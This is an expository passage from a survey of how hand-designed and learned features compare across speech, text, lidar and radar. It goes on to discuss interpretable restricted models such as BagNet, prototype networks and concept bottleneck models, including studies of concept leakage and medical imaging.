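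Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run. Earlier studies disagreed about how well language models that also accept pictures classify images, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) traces the disagreement to the test protocols. Some protocols threw away answers that were not on the list of categories, and others offered wrong options that were too easy to rule out. A one-point gap on ImageNet between a readable model and an opaque one is therefore weak evidence that either is better at recognising things.

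Learned features have also taken over SIFT's former role. Engineers can now use the outputs of a network already trained on unlabelled photographs as features for many tasks, without changing its parameters.

### Speech

For speech, the standard hand-made features were cepstral coefficients. Software cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 sound samples each, and measures each frame's energy at each frequency. It adds up the energy in a few dozen bands, which are narrow for low tones and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each total. A cosine transform then separates the broad shape of this spectrum from its fine detail. The broad shape depends mostly on the position of the tongue and lips, and the fine detail mostly on the pitch of the voice. Since English words don't change with pitch, engineers kept about 13 numbers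 for the broad shape and dropped the rest.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how recognisers used these coefficients. They divided each speech sound into short stages, which also depended on the neighbouring sounds. For each stage, a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell curves) gave the probability of the measured coefficients. A hidden Markov model, which held the probabilities of moving from one stage to the next, then found a likely sequence of stages and so of words.

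This design has a clear logic, but the finished model was huge. On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, the Gaussian system had 9,304 stages with 40 bell curves each. Engineers had added rates of change to the original coefficients and compressed the result to 39 numbers, so each curve needed 39 averages, 39 spreads and a weight, or 79 parameters. The whole model had 9,304 × 40 × 79, or 29.4 million, parameters.

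Microsoft researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks and kept the hidden Markov model. Their results separate the effects of several changes. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken:

| Model | Training speech | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 29.4 | 27.4% |
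| Network, 1 hidden layer, 1 frame | 309 hours | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer, 11 frames | 309 hours | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network, 7 hidden layers, 11 frames | 309 hours | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| Same, with improved training labels | 309 hours | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| Same, with small weights removed | 309 hours | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 102.4 | 18.6% |

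A shallow network that received one frame at a time did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding the five frames on either side lowered its error by 3.7 points, and spreading the same number of parameters over seven layers lowered it by another 6.1 points. The benefit of depth fits the theory that speech, like images, has parts within parts, although one benchmark isn't enough to confirm it.

The network with 15.2 million weights also did as well as a Gaussian system that had 102.4 million parameters, was trained on more than six times as much speech and made several passes over each recording. The more accurate design was the smaller one, but both are far too large for anyone to work through by hand.

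Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, report that the gain carried over to recordings unlike those in training. The error fell from 30.8% to 22.9% for voicemails and from 33.9% to 24.4% for teleconferences. In a separate test on broadcast news, for which IBM had tuned its features with particular care, the networks reduced the error only from 18.8% to 17.5%. In another, on Google's voice input, they reduced it from 16.0% to 12.3%, although the Gaussian system had been trained on much more speech.

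Most of these networks still received engineered features, and they learned from labels produced by a Gaussian system, which marked the stage each frame belonged to. But engineers soon began to remove the later steps of the processing. On TIMIT, a small benchmark for recognising single speech sounds, Hinton and colleagues list an error of 22.4% for a network that used the standard coefficients and 20.7% for one that used the energies in the frequency bands, without the cosine transform. The second network also had eight layers instead of six, so the change in features may not explain the whole improvement. Hinton and colleagues also cite evidence that further hand-made corrections, such as adjusting for the length of a speaker's vocal tract, help shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learn something similar.

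*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems, with results up to 27 March 2026. The best has an average word error rate of 5.42% on English test sets, which is not directly comparable with the Switchboard figures because the recordings are different. Gaussian mixtures are not among the listed model types. The leading systems that state their size in their names have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and six of the top ten use a large language model to write out the text.

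Most leading systems still start from a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time. Others, such as those based on a network called wav2vec 2.0, learn from the waveform itself. The best waveform system ranks only 53rd in English, but in a test on five other languages its average error is 4.39%, against 4.81% for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, which uses spectrograms. The two systems also differ in training data and in the number of languages they cover (1,676 for the waveform system and 99 for Whisper), so we can't tell from either ranking whether spectrograms are better than waveforms.

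### Text

Text looks like an exception because words have meanings. The simplest hand-made representation counts how often each word occurs in a document, and a linear model gives each word's count a weight. People can read these weights. For example, it is obvious why "refund" might have a large positive weight in a model that sorts complaints. Word counts often work well for tasks that depend on a document's topic.

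They fail when the answer depends on how words combine. Consider two short radiology reports:

- "Large effusion. No pneumothorax."
- "Large pneumothorax. No effusion."

Both contain the same four words once each, so any model that uses only word counts, however complicated, must give the same output for both. Yet the second patient has a collapsed lung and the first does not. The word "pneumothorax" has a meaning of its own, but words behave as raw input in the sense that what each one contributes to the diagnosis depends on its neighbours, as with a pixel.

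Engineers tried to solve the problem by counting pairs of neighbouring words, so that "no pneumothorax" got its own column. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs and 8 trillion possible triples, and most of them never occur in the training data. Pairs also miss "no evidence of pneumothorax", where two words separate "no" from "pneumothorax".

Parse features handle some of these cases. A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, for example which noun a "no" belongs to, and a designer can turn its results into features such as "the finding is negated". The designer also needs rules for phrases such as "the pneumothorax has resolved", "rule out pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax is less likely". Each rule is readable, but there are always more phrasings to cover, and a parsing error spoils every feature that depends on it.

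Pretrained language models learn from context instead. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has about 340 million parameters in its larger version. It was trained to guess missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. To guess well, it had to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "pneumothorax" gets different numbers after "no" than after "large". Engineers then trained the same network a little further on their own task.

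Hand-made features at first did slightly better than learned ones on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a benchmark from 2015. The corpus contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier with hand-made features, mainly words, word pairs and the overlap between the sentences, got 78.2% right, and a small neural network got 77.6%. By 2019 a model based on BERT, which is first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, had reached 91.6%.

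In 2026, few researchers design features for text. General-purpose language models can do most text tasks from a written instruction, without examples. People still use word counts where speed, cost or a readable weight for each word matters more than a few more points of accuracy.

### Lidar

A lidar scan is a list of points in no particular order. The points are dense on nearby surfaces and sparse on distant ones, and most of the space around the car has none. Designers of hand-made features usually divided this space into small boxes, called voxels, and described the contents of each. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) reports that some recorded only whether a voxel contained any points, while others calculated six statistics from its points or measured its distance to the nearest surface. Other designers projected the points onto a map seen from above and treated it as an image.

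Hand-made summary statistics are easy to explain but lose information. A voxel with 35 points holds 140 numbers, four per point. Six statistics can't distinguish all the shapes those points can form, so a piece of a car door and a piece of a hedge may get similar values.

PointNet, a 2016 network, removed the summaries. It applies the same small network to every point, then keeps the highest value that any point produced for each learned feature, so the order of the points doesn't matter. But PointNet worked on about 1,000 points at a time, and a lidar scan has around 100,000.

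VoxelNet combines the two ideas by keeping the voxels and learning what to calculate inside them. For cars, each voxel is 40 centimetres high and 20 centimetres wide and long, which gives 10 × 400 × 352, or about 1.4 million voxels, more than 90% of them empty. The network takes at most 35 points from each voxel and adds to each point its distance from the average position of the points in that voxel. It then processes each point as PointNet does to produce 128 learned features for the voxel. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring voxels, and a last stage outputs boxes around the objects.

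Zhou and Tuzel report that VoxelNet beat earlier lidar methods by a large margin at detecting cars on KITTI, a benchmark of recorded street scenes. To isolate the benefit of learned features, they also built a version of similar size with hand-made features, and VoxelNet beat it too.

The part that replaced the hand-made statistics has only 7 × 16 + 32 × 64 + 128 × 128 = 18,544 weights, calculated from the layer sizes and leaving aside a few constants, compared with 60 million in AlexNet. It applies the same weights to every voxel. Despite its small size, it is opaque, because nobody designed the 128 features it calculates and they have no names.

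Current lidar detectors learn their features, but many still sort the points into voxels or vertical columns first. The driving experiments cover how driving systems use lidar and radar together with cameras.

### Radar

Radar had the most readable of all the traditional methods. A car radar sends out pulses or sweeps of radio waves and applies two Fourier transforms to the echoes, one to separate distances and one to separate speeds. The result is a map in which each cell holds the strength of the echo at one distance and one speed. The traditional detector then compares every cell with its surroundings:

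report an object if the strength of the cell > α × average strength of N neighbouring cells

Engineers can calculate α instead of training it. If the background is random noise of the usual kind, the probability that noise alone triggers a report is

P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

With 16 neighbours and a permitted probability of one in a million, α is about 22. A map of 256 distances and 128 speeds has 32,768 cells, so at 20 maps a second noise would cause roughly two false reports every three seconds. Unlike with any learned detector in this history, the engineer can calculate this false-report rate before the radar leaves the laboratory and explain each report by a single comparison.

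But the rule uses only signal strength. Suppose the background has a strength of 1 and a pedestrian's echo has a strength of 30. The threshold is 22, so the radar reports the pedestrian. If a lorry then stops nearby and its echo of 1,000 falls into one of the 16 neighbouring cells, the average rises to about 63 and the threshold to about 1,400, so the radar no longer reports the pedestrian. Engineers have invented variants, such as ones that ignore the strongest neighbours, but each variant fixes one weakness and introduces another.

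Designers used Doppler signatures to tell what kind of object caused a radar echo. When a person walks, the torso moves at a steady speed while the arms and legs swing faster and slower, so the echo spreads over several speeds in rhythm with the steps. A bicycle's wheels produce a different pattern, and a parked car produces almost none. Designers measured the width of the spread and the duration of each cycle, and gave these numbers to a simple classifier. Each number has a physical meaning, but a pedestrian who stands still has hardly any signature to measure.

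Learned detectors take the whole map as input, often with the direction of the echoes added, and can use patterns across many cells and several sweeps. In principle, such a network can detect the weak, rhythmic echo of a person walking next to a lorry. Networks that receive only the points above the threshold can't recover what the threshold has removed.

Radar has had no turning point as clear as the 2012 ImageNet contest. Public datasets were late to include radar data from before the threshold step, and those that do are small and come from different sensors. There is therefore less evidence for learned features in radar than in images or speech, and traditional processing remains common in 2026.

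### The same question for tables

Companies and hospitals mostly keep data in tables, where choosing a readable model seems to lose less accuracy. The best-known figure comes from Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou, who compared readable and opaque models on 90 tabular datasets. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, a readable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), which summarizes a magazine article on the same research, also gives 70%.

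The study's detailed results do not fit this description well. The best opaque model did better than the best readable one on 62 of 90 datasets (68.89%), and the readable model was at least as good on the other 28. The popular articles can still be consistent with these results if they count small losses as no loss, since the study found that the gap was small for most datasets and very large for a few. But the articles don't define a small loss, and the two percentages are so close that a mix-up is possible. It is safer to conclude that opaque models usually did better, mostly by a small margin.

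Goethals and her colleagues counted a model as readable only if it was a decision tree, a list of rules or a linear model with at most seven elements, reasoning that people can hold about seven things in mind. The opaque group consisted of random forests (averages of many decision trees), support vector machines with curved boundaries, networks with one hidden layer, and versions of the readable models with more than 50 elements. For each dataset, they picked the model in each group that scored best on the test data. The opaque group had more candidates, so one was more likely to score well by luck, which may exaggerate the group's lead. But it included neither boosted trees nor the newer networks for tables, so a repeat of the study today might find larger gaps.

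Goethals and her colleagues also looked for properties of the data that predict the gap. It tended to be larger when no straight boundary could separate the two classes, and smaller when many columns were irrelevant to the answer. The second pattern agrees with the theory that noise makes simple models more likely to match complex ones. They then trained readable models on the predictions of the best opaque model instead of the original answers, which made the readable models slightly more accurate on average. Perhaps the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise.

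None of this applies to raw inputs such as images, where a model limited to seven elements could use only seven pixels. INSEAD Knowledge lists medical images and the vision systems of autonomous vehicles among the uses where an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option. This is a judgement about the field and not a finding of the study, which did not test any images.

### What is left of hand design

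People still design parts of the systems that learn their own features. Most speech systems still receive spectrograms, many lidar detectors still use voxels, and radar networks usually work on maps computed with Fourier transforms. VoxelNet's designers also chose, among other things, the size of a voxel and a standard car 3.9 metres long, which the network adjusts to fit each real car.

The steps that survived mostly rearrange the data, using engineers' knowledge of the sensor or the physics. A Fourier transform sorts an echo by frequency and can be undone without loss. A voxel grid groups neighbouring points, and a network can still use their exact coordinates. In most of the steps that disappeared, engineers chose early on which information to keep, for example by reducing speech to 13 coefficients or a voxel to six statistics. Some surviving steps also discard information. A spectrogram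 with wide frequency bands loses some detail, and VoxelNet keeps at most 35 points per voxel.

The hand-made steps that remain make only the start of the process transparent. A trained person can recognise some speech sounds in a spectrogram and see a car in a voxel grid, but the network then calculates features that nobody has named.

### Why the rankings contain no readable rival

These benchmarks mostly compared one opaque model with another, so they give little evidence that readable models can't compete on raw inputs. A Fisher vector classifier with 33 million weights and a Gaussian speech model with 29.4 million parameters are not readable in any useful sense, even though people designed their features. In 2012, models that learned their features beat models whose features were fixed before training. The main exceptions are the radar threshold and word counts, which were readable but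 proved too limited for harder tasks.

Benchmark rankings also depend on which models people choose to enter. The ImageNet challenge scored models only on their errors, so no team had a reason to give up even half a percentage point of accuracy for a model that users could follow. After AlexNet, nearly everybody worked on deep networks, which is partly why readable models are absent from today's rankings.

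The history of neural networks shows that such an absence can be temporary. Hinton and colleagues recall that researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer for speech about two decades earlier, but the gains were too small for them to replace Gaussian mixtures. Computers were too slow and training methods too weak for deeper networks. In the rankings of 2008, hand-made features still led on speech, but learned ones overtook them within four years. Readable models for raw inputs could be in a similar position now, or they could have a real limit. A more direct test is to restrict a successful network to small patches of the image or to named concepts and measure how much accuracy it loses.

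## Controlled experiments: models restricted to features people can name

Researchers can restrict a successful network to features that people can recognise, then measure how much accuracy it loses. The best-known prediction is that it need not lose any. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

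Her case is strongest for tables whose columns have clear meanings. For images, she claims only that "some forms of interpretability" can be built into networks "without losing accuracy", so how much the claim covers depends on which forms she means. She writes that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but most of her examples, such as predicting reoffending or loan defaults, use tables.

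Rudin also objects that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. This objection applies to every experiment of this kind, so the measured loss may overstate how much accuracy a readable model must give up, since a better readable model may exist. The measurement may also be too low, because a network may keep its accuracy by using unnamed features hidden behind the named ones.

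### BagNet adds up small patches

An ordinary convolutional network combines small windows layer by layer, so units in higher layers depend on larger areas of the image. Two layers with windows of three by three pixels cover five by five pixels, three layers cover seven by seven, and a unit near the top depends on most of the image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) limited this growth by shrinking many of the windows in ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, to a single pixel. No unit could then depend on more than a patch of 33 by 33 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224.

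The resulting model, BagNet, calculates 2,048 learned features for each patch. A weighted sum of these features gives the patch's evidence for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. BagNet then averages the evidence over all patches and picks the category with the highest average.

Each patch therefore contributes a known amount to the answer, whatever the rest of the image contains. A heatmap of these amounts is part of the calculation, whereas a saliency map is an estimate made afterwards. But an average ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

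BagNet's top five guesses included the right category for 87.6% of photographs with 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. VGG-16, an ordinary network from 2014, reached 90.1%, and the unmodified ResNet-50 reached about 93%. The restriction to 33-pixel patches therefore raises errors from about 7 to about 12 per hundred photographs.

In return, people can look up which patches count towards a category. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often show fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Lettering counts towards "book jacket", so BagNet confuses book jackets with printed T-shirts. It also labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces resembled a green apple. Finding such shortcuts in an ordinary network would take much more work.

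Only the step that adds up the patches is transparent, though. A deep network still turns each patch's 1,089 pixels into 2,048 unnamed features. A person can guess that a patch matters because it contains fingers, but no quantity in the model stands for "fingers".

Some opaque networks may work more like BagNet than their design suggests. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but destroyed the overall shapes. People find such images hard to recognise, but VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of them correctly. In deeper and more accurate networks, each part's contribution to the classification depended more on distant parts of the image. Part of these networks' lead over BagNet therefore probably comes from relations between parts, which BagNet can't capture because it averages over patches.

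### Prototype networks compare parts of images

Prototype networks justify an answer by comparing parts of a new image with parts of training images. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) explain and retrain three of these networks, including ProtoPNet, which made the idea popular.

In their version of ProtoPNet, a convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of seven by seven positions, each with a list of 128 numbers. The model also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length, and each belongs to one category. It measures the distance d between every prototype and every position and converts it into a similarity:

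similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest similarity anywhere in the grid. It then computes each category's score as a weighted sum of these values.

Training moves the prototypes closer to patches from their own category and away from patches from other categories. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image, so users can see the image it came from. In Rudin's example, the network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training set. The network uses these comparisons to compute its answer, so they aren't a post hoc explanation.

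Rudin reports that such networks were approximately as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Schlinge and colleagues' results can't confirm or refute this, because they trained no ordinary network for comparison and acknowledge that their training was not optimal. On CUB, a benchmark of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, their ProtoPNet was 70.2% accurate, and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, were 67.3% and 74.0% accurate.

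For an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active, meaning that their similarity was at least a tenth of the highest one. The score for each species gives weight to only about 14 prototypes on average, so a person could check one species' score, but checking why that species beat the other 199 would take far longer. PIPNet had only about 68 active prototypes per photograph, yet it was the most accurate of the three models.

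A more basic problem is that a comparison can be a real part of the calculation without showing the resemblance that the pictures suggest. Brendel and Bethge note that two patches can have similar lists of numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise. Each position in the grid can also depend on much more of the photograph than the patch the user sees. Schlinge and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression artefacts, which people barely notice, caused problems for ProtoPNet.

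### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts, unlike prototypes, which are pictures without names. One part of the model estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, and another part calculates the answer from these estimates. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) give the example of melanoma, a skin cancer, where the concepts could include dots and streaks on the skin.

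Suppose the second part uses the formula

score = −2 + 1.5 × dots + 2 × streaks

and a positive score means melanoma. If the model estimates dots at 0.9 and streaks at 0.8, the score is 0.95. A dermatologist who sees no streaks can set that value to zero, and the score drops to −0.65. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. BagNet and ProtoPNet offer nothing quite like it.

Few real datasets have reliable concept labels, so Skirzyński and colleagues drew cartoon robots of two types and chose the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts. An opaque network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept model that used exactly the body parts in the rule got 84.5%, partly because it could not detect whether a robot had knees. When someone with perfect knowledge corrected at most one concept per robot, the concept model's accuracy rose to 91.8%. With a simulated expert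 who was right about each concept 80% of the time, it reached 88.6%, about the same as the opaque network, which got no such help.

The advantage disappeared when the list of concepts was incomplete. In another test, the list named only the foot shapes that occurred in the training images, and 40% of the test robots had other feet. Even with every listed concept corrected perfectly, the model stayed about two points below the opaque network, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list. Three designs that let extra information from the image through did not beat the opaque network either.

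Concept models did much better than the opaque network at checking images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how many boards each model could decide without human help while being right 99% of the time. The basic concept model could decide 80% of the boards and the opaque network 2.6%. However, the concept model was also trained on labels for each of the 27 concepts, while the opaque network had to learn from a single "valid" or "invalid" label per board, with only 1,000 boards in the dataset.

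### How concept scores leak

A concept score can carry information unrelated to its name, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a melanoma model might give streaks a score of 0.62 for small lesions and 0.68 for large ones. Both scores mean "probably streaks", but the second part of the model can use the difference to infer the lesion's size, and a user reading the scores would not notice.

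Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrated the effect with robots whose concept labels came from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The basic concept model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. When the researchers replaced all its concept values with the true ones, accuracy fell to 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. They then rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1. This didn't change which concepts counted as present, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the model had relied on the exact scores. If a diagnostic model did the same, a doctor who corrected a mistaken concept could make the diagnosis worse.

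### The audit of the bird benchmark

Most of the evidence that concept models can be accurate comes from CUB, where published models name more than 70% of the species correctly. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examines the source of this accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues first trained classifiers on the concepts alone, without any pixels. These concepts were visible attributes of each bird, such as the shape of its beak, recorded by an online worker. Concept models normally use 112 of them. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the correct species for 37.5% of the birds. Guessing gives 0.5%, so the annotations are informative, but they don't explain an accuracy above 70%.

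Noise in the annotations may account for part of the gap. Only one worker described each photograph, and some workers recorded features of the tail when only the head was visible. Yes-or-no annotations also leave out matters of degree, such as how strongly a beak curves, which a network can measure from the pixels. The 37.5% would probably be higher with better annotations, so Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the centre of a plausible range, not as an upper limit.

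To reduce noise in the labels that concept models usually learn from, researchers take a majority vote within each species and give every photograph of that species the same 112 labels. These labels match the workers' annotations for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, or 84% when counting only annotations the workers were certain about. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the species label marks as absent, for instance because only a minority of the species has that plumage.

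A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% on the species labels, but common concept models score about 95%. The easiest way to reach 95% is to recognise the species first and then fill in its typical features, including legs hidden behind a branch, in which case the model would not be using the concepts to identify the species.

To locate the extra information, Saralajew and colleagues trained concept detectors on patches of different sizes. They then froze the concept scores and fitted a simple linear model to predict the species from those scores alone:

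| Largest patch behind a concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about the species thus came from outside the local patch, but not all of it is necessarily leakage. A patch of 33 pixels may be too small to show the shape of a wing, so the restriction also removes legitimate evidence, and concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues also warn that replacing one network with another may change more than the patch size.

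They point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true annotations support. This comparison is rough, because the 43% comes from a model trained on species labels and the 37.5% from annotations of single photographs. The same patch model reached only 25% when trained on those annotations.

The training method also mattered. When the detectors with 33-pixel patches learned species and concepts together, their scores predicted species more accurately (55%, up from 43%) but concepts less accurately (71%, down from 90%).

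Some models can also use information beyond the concept scores. A concept embedding model keeps a list of numbers for each concept in addition to the score that the user sees. The one in the audit named 76.9% of the species correctly, while a linear model that used only the visible scores reached 69.7%. With labels for single photographs, the gap grew from 7 percentage points to 15. Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. The model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of the cases, and a user could not have learned why from the scores.

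Small patches did not guarantee that the scores measured the concepts they were named for, either. In the 33-pixel model trained on species labels, the patch with the strongest response lay near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often scored wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the best clue to the species. When the same network design was trained on labels for single photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%, so the labels influence what a concept score measures.

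All this applies to one dataset, but it is the one researchers use most to show that concept models are accurate. Saralajew and colleagues did not test what happens when people correct the scores.

### A defence of leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage isn't always harmful. In Saralajew and colleagues' summary, a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, as long as the leakage is confined to its proper place. This is attractive in cases like the robots, whose feet weren't on the list of concepts. Birdwatchers also recognise many species by a general impression that a list of 112 attributes doesn't capture.

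Saralajew and colleagues agree that CUB's list is incomplete and that not every gain in accuracy is a defect. They ask only that researchers find the source of a gain before crediting it to the concepts. A model with some leakage may well be the best choice in practice, but part of its accuracy comes from unnamed quantities, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that accurate image models must be opaque.

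### Concepts added to a finished network

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many researchers add concepts to a network that is already trained. A post hoc concept bottleneck model leaves that network unchanged. It learns a projection that turns the network's internal values into concept scores and a classifier that uses those scores. The concept labels come from a different dataset or from a model that matches images with words.

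Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the projection with random numbers, so that each "concept" was a meaningless weighted sum. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, the named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

Random sums work because they preserve the information in the network's internal values. Suppose those values are 3 and 5 for some image. The sums 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 and 3 − 5 = −2 mean nothing by themselves, but anyone who knows the weights can solve for 3 and 5. The classifier can do something equivalent. A real network has hundreds or thousands of internal values, but fewer sums may be enough if the values vary in only a limited number of independent ways.

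Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts and the rule that leads from concepts to the 36 classes. They compared the classifier that each model had learned with one that applied the true rule to the model's concept scores:

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy, learned classifier | Accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|
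| true labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% |
| true labels, visually different images | 100% | 21% |
| labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

A learned classifier can adapt to the scores whatever they stand for, but the true rule works only if the score for "striped" measures stripes. Random errors in the labels did little damage because they cancel out over many examples, unlike systematic errors such as a labelling model marking a boat wherever there is water. The 4% is probably an extreme case, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and had trouble with geometric shapes on a white background. Even so, all five models looked almost perfect by the usual measure. A concept model's accuracy is therefore not evidence for readable models until someone has checked what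 its scores measure.

### Medical images

These designs should suit medicine, because doctors already have names for much of what they look for. The best-known example is a system for retinal scans that Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published in 2018. One network turns a three-dimensional scan into a tissue map, which labels every point as one of 15 types, such as a layer of the retina, a pocket of fluid or an imaging artefact. A second network receives only this map and produces a diagnosis and one of four referral recommendations, from urgent treatment to observation. The map is a structured intermediate representation that people can read, and some driving systems have one too.

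On 997 patients, the system's referral recommendation was wrong for 5.5%. The two best specialists working from the same scans were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, and most of the clinicians matched the system once they also had photographs of the eye and case notes. The map made the system easier to adapt to a different make of scanner. The error rate rose to 46.6% on scans from the new device, but fell to 3.4% after De Fauw and colleagues retrained only the mapping network, using 152 scans from that device. The diagnosing network did not have to change because a map of the retina means the same thing whichever scanner was used.

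An ophthalmologist can compare the map with the scan and spot a missing pocket of fluid. But another deep network turns the map into a diagnosis, and that step is opaque too. The main comparison was with clinicians, so it doesn't show how well an opaque network trained on the same scans would have done.

Mammography provides a direct comparison. Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021, is an opaque network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. In 2024, Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues presented AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's early layers but replaces the later ones with a comparison between the left and right breast. The risk score depends on the size of the largest difference between them, and the user can see where that difference is.

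Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on mammograms from nearly 82,000 patients. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. Guessing would score 0.5, so the difference between the breasts, an idea any radiologist can understand, accounts for most of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The remaining gap is statistically significant, so Rudin's own group measured a loss of accuracy. AsymMirai also compares the breasts using learned features, so it shows users where the breasts differ but not how.

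Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, found no such loss with ultrasound videos of the heart. Their model estimates the volume of the left ventricle when it is full and after it has contracted. It then calculates the ejection fraction, the share of the blood that the heart pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

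The average error was 6.89 percentage points, compared with 7.13 for a model that predicted the ejection fraction directly, a difference that could be due to chance. But the direct model was a weak baseline. Another opaque video network had an error of 4.81 points, and predicting the same value for every patient gives an error of 9.10.

The volumes themselves were useless, because the model put the full volume between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres for every patient, while the true average was 91.6. Its training had rewarded only an accurate ejection fraction, which depends on the ratio between the two volumes and not on their size. Volumes of 100 and 40 millilitres give 60%, and so do volumes of 2 and 0.8. When Han and Kim also trained the model on the true volumes, its average error for the full volume fell from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, and its error for the ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points.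 In the original model, the named quantities carried too little information, which is the opposite of leakage.

With CT scans, restricting models to relevant findings did not reduce accuracy. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) collected 376,194 short findings from radiology reports. Their system describes each scan by how well it matches these findings, and linear models use the description to predict 221 conditions recorded in patients' health records. A phrase about calcified arteries ranked first for 20 of the conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Calcification becomes more common with age but is not evidence of depression, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up such general signs of ageing.

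Wu and colleagues then limited the models for 86 conditions to findings clinically related to the condition, typically less than half a percent of the list. The average AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.751. They also compared the unrestricted system with CT-CLIP, an opaque network. Over all 221 conditions, their system had an average AUC of 0.709 and CT-CLIP had 0.662. The two systems had learned from different data, so the named findings may not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues' system also uses an opaque network to calculate how well a scan matches each finding, so leakage remains possible.

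In other medical tasks, networks still detect the concepts poorly. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 score of 63% for concepts in skin images and 39% for findings in chest X-rays. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the concepts that are present and reports few that are not. The other models in the comparison, also concept models, scored no higher on the X-rays. A radiologist who used such a model would have to correct it often, which would remove much of the benefit of using it.

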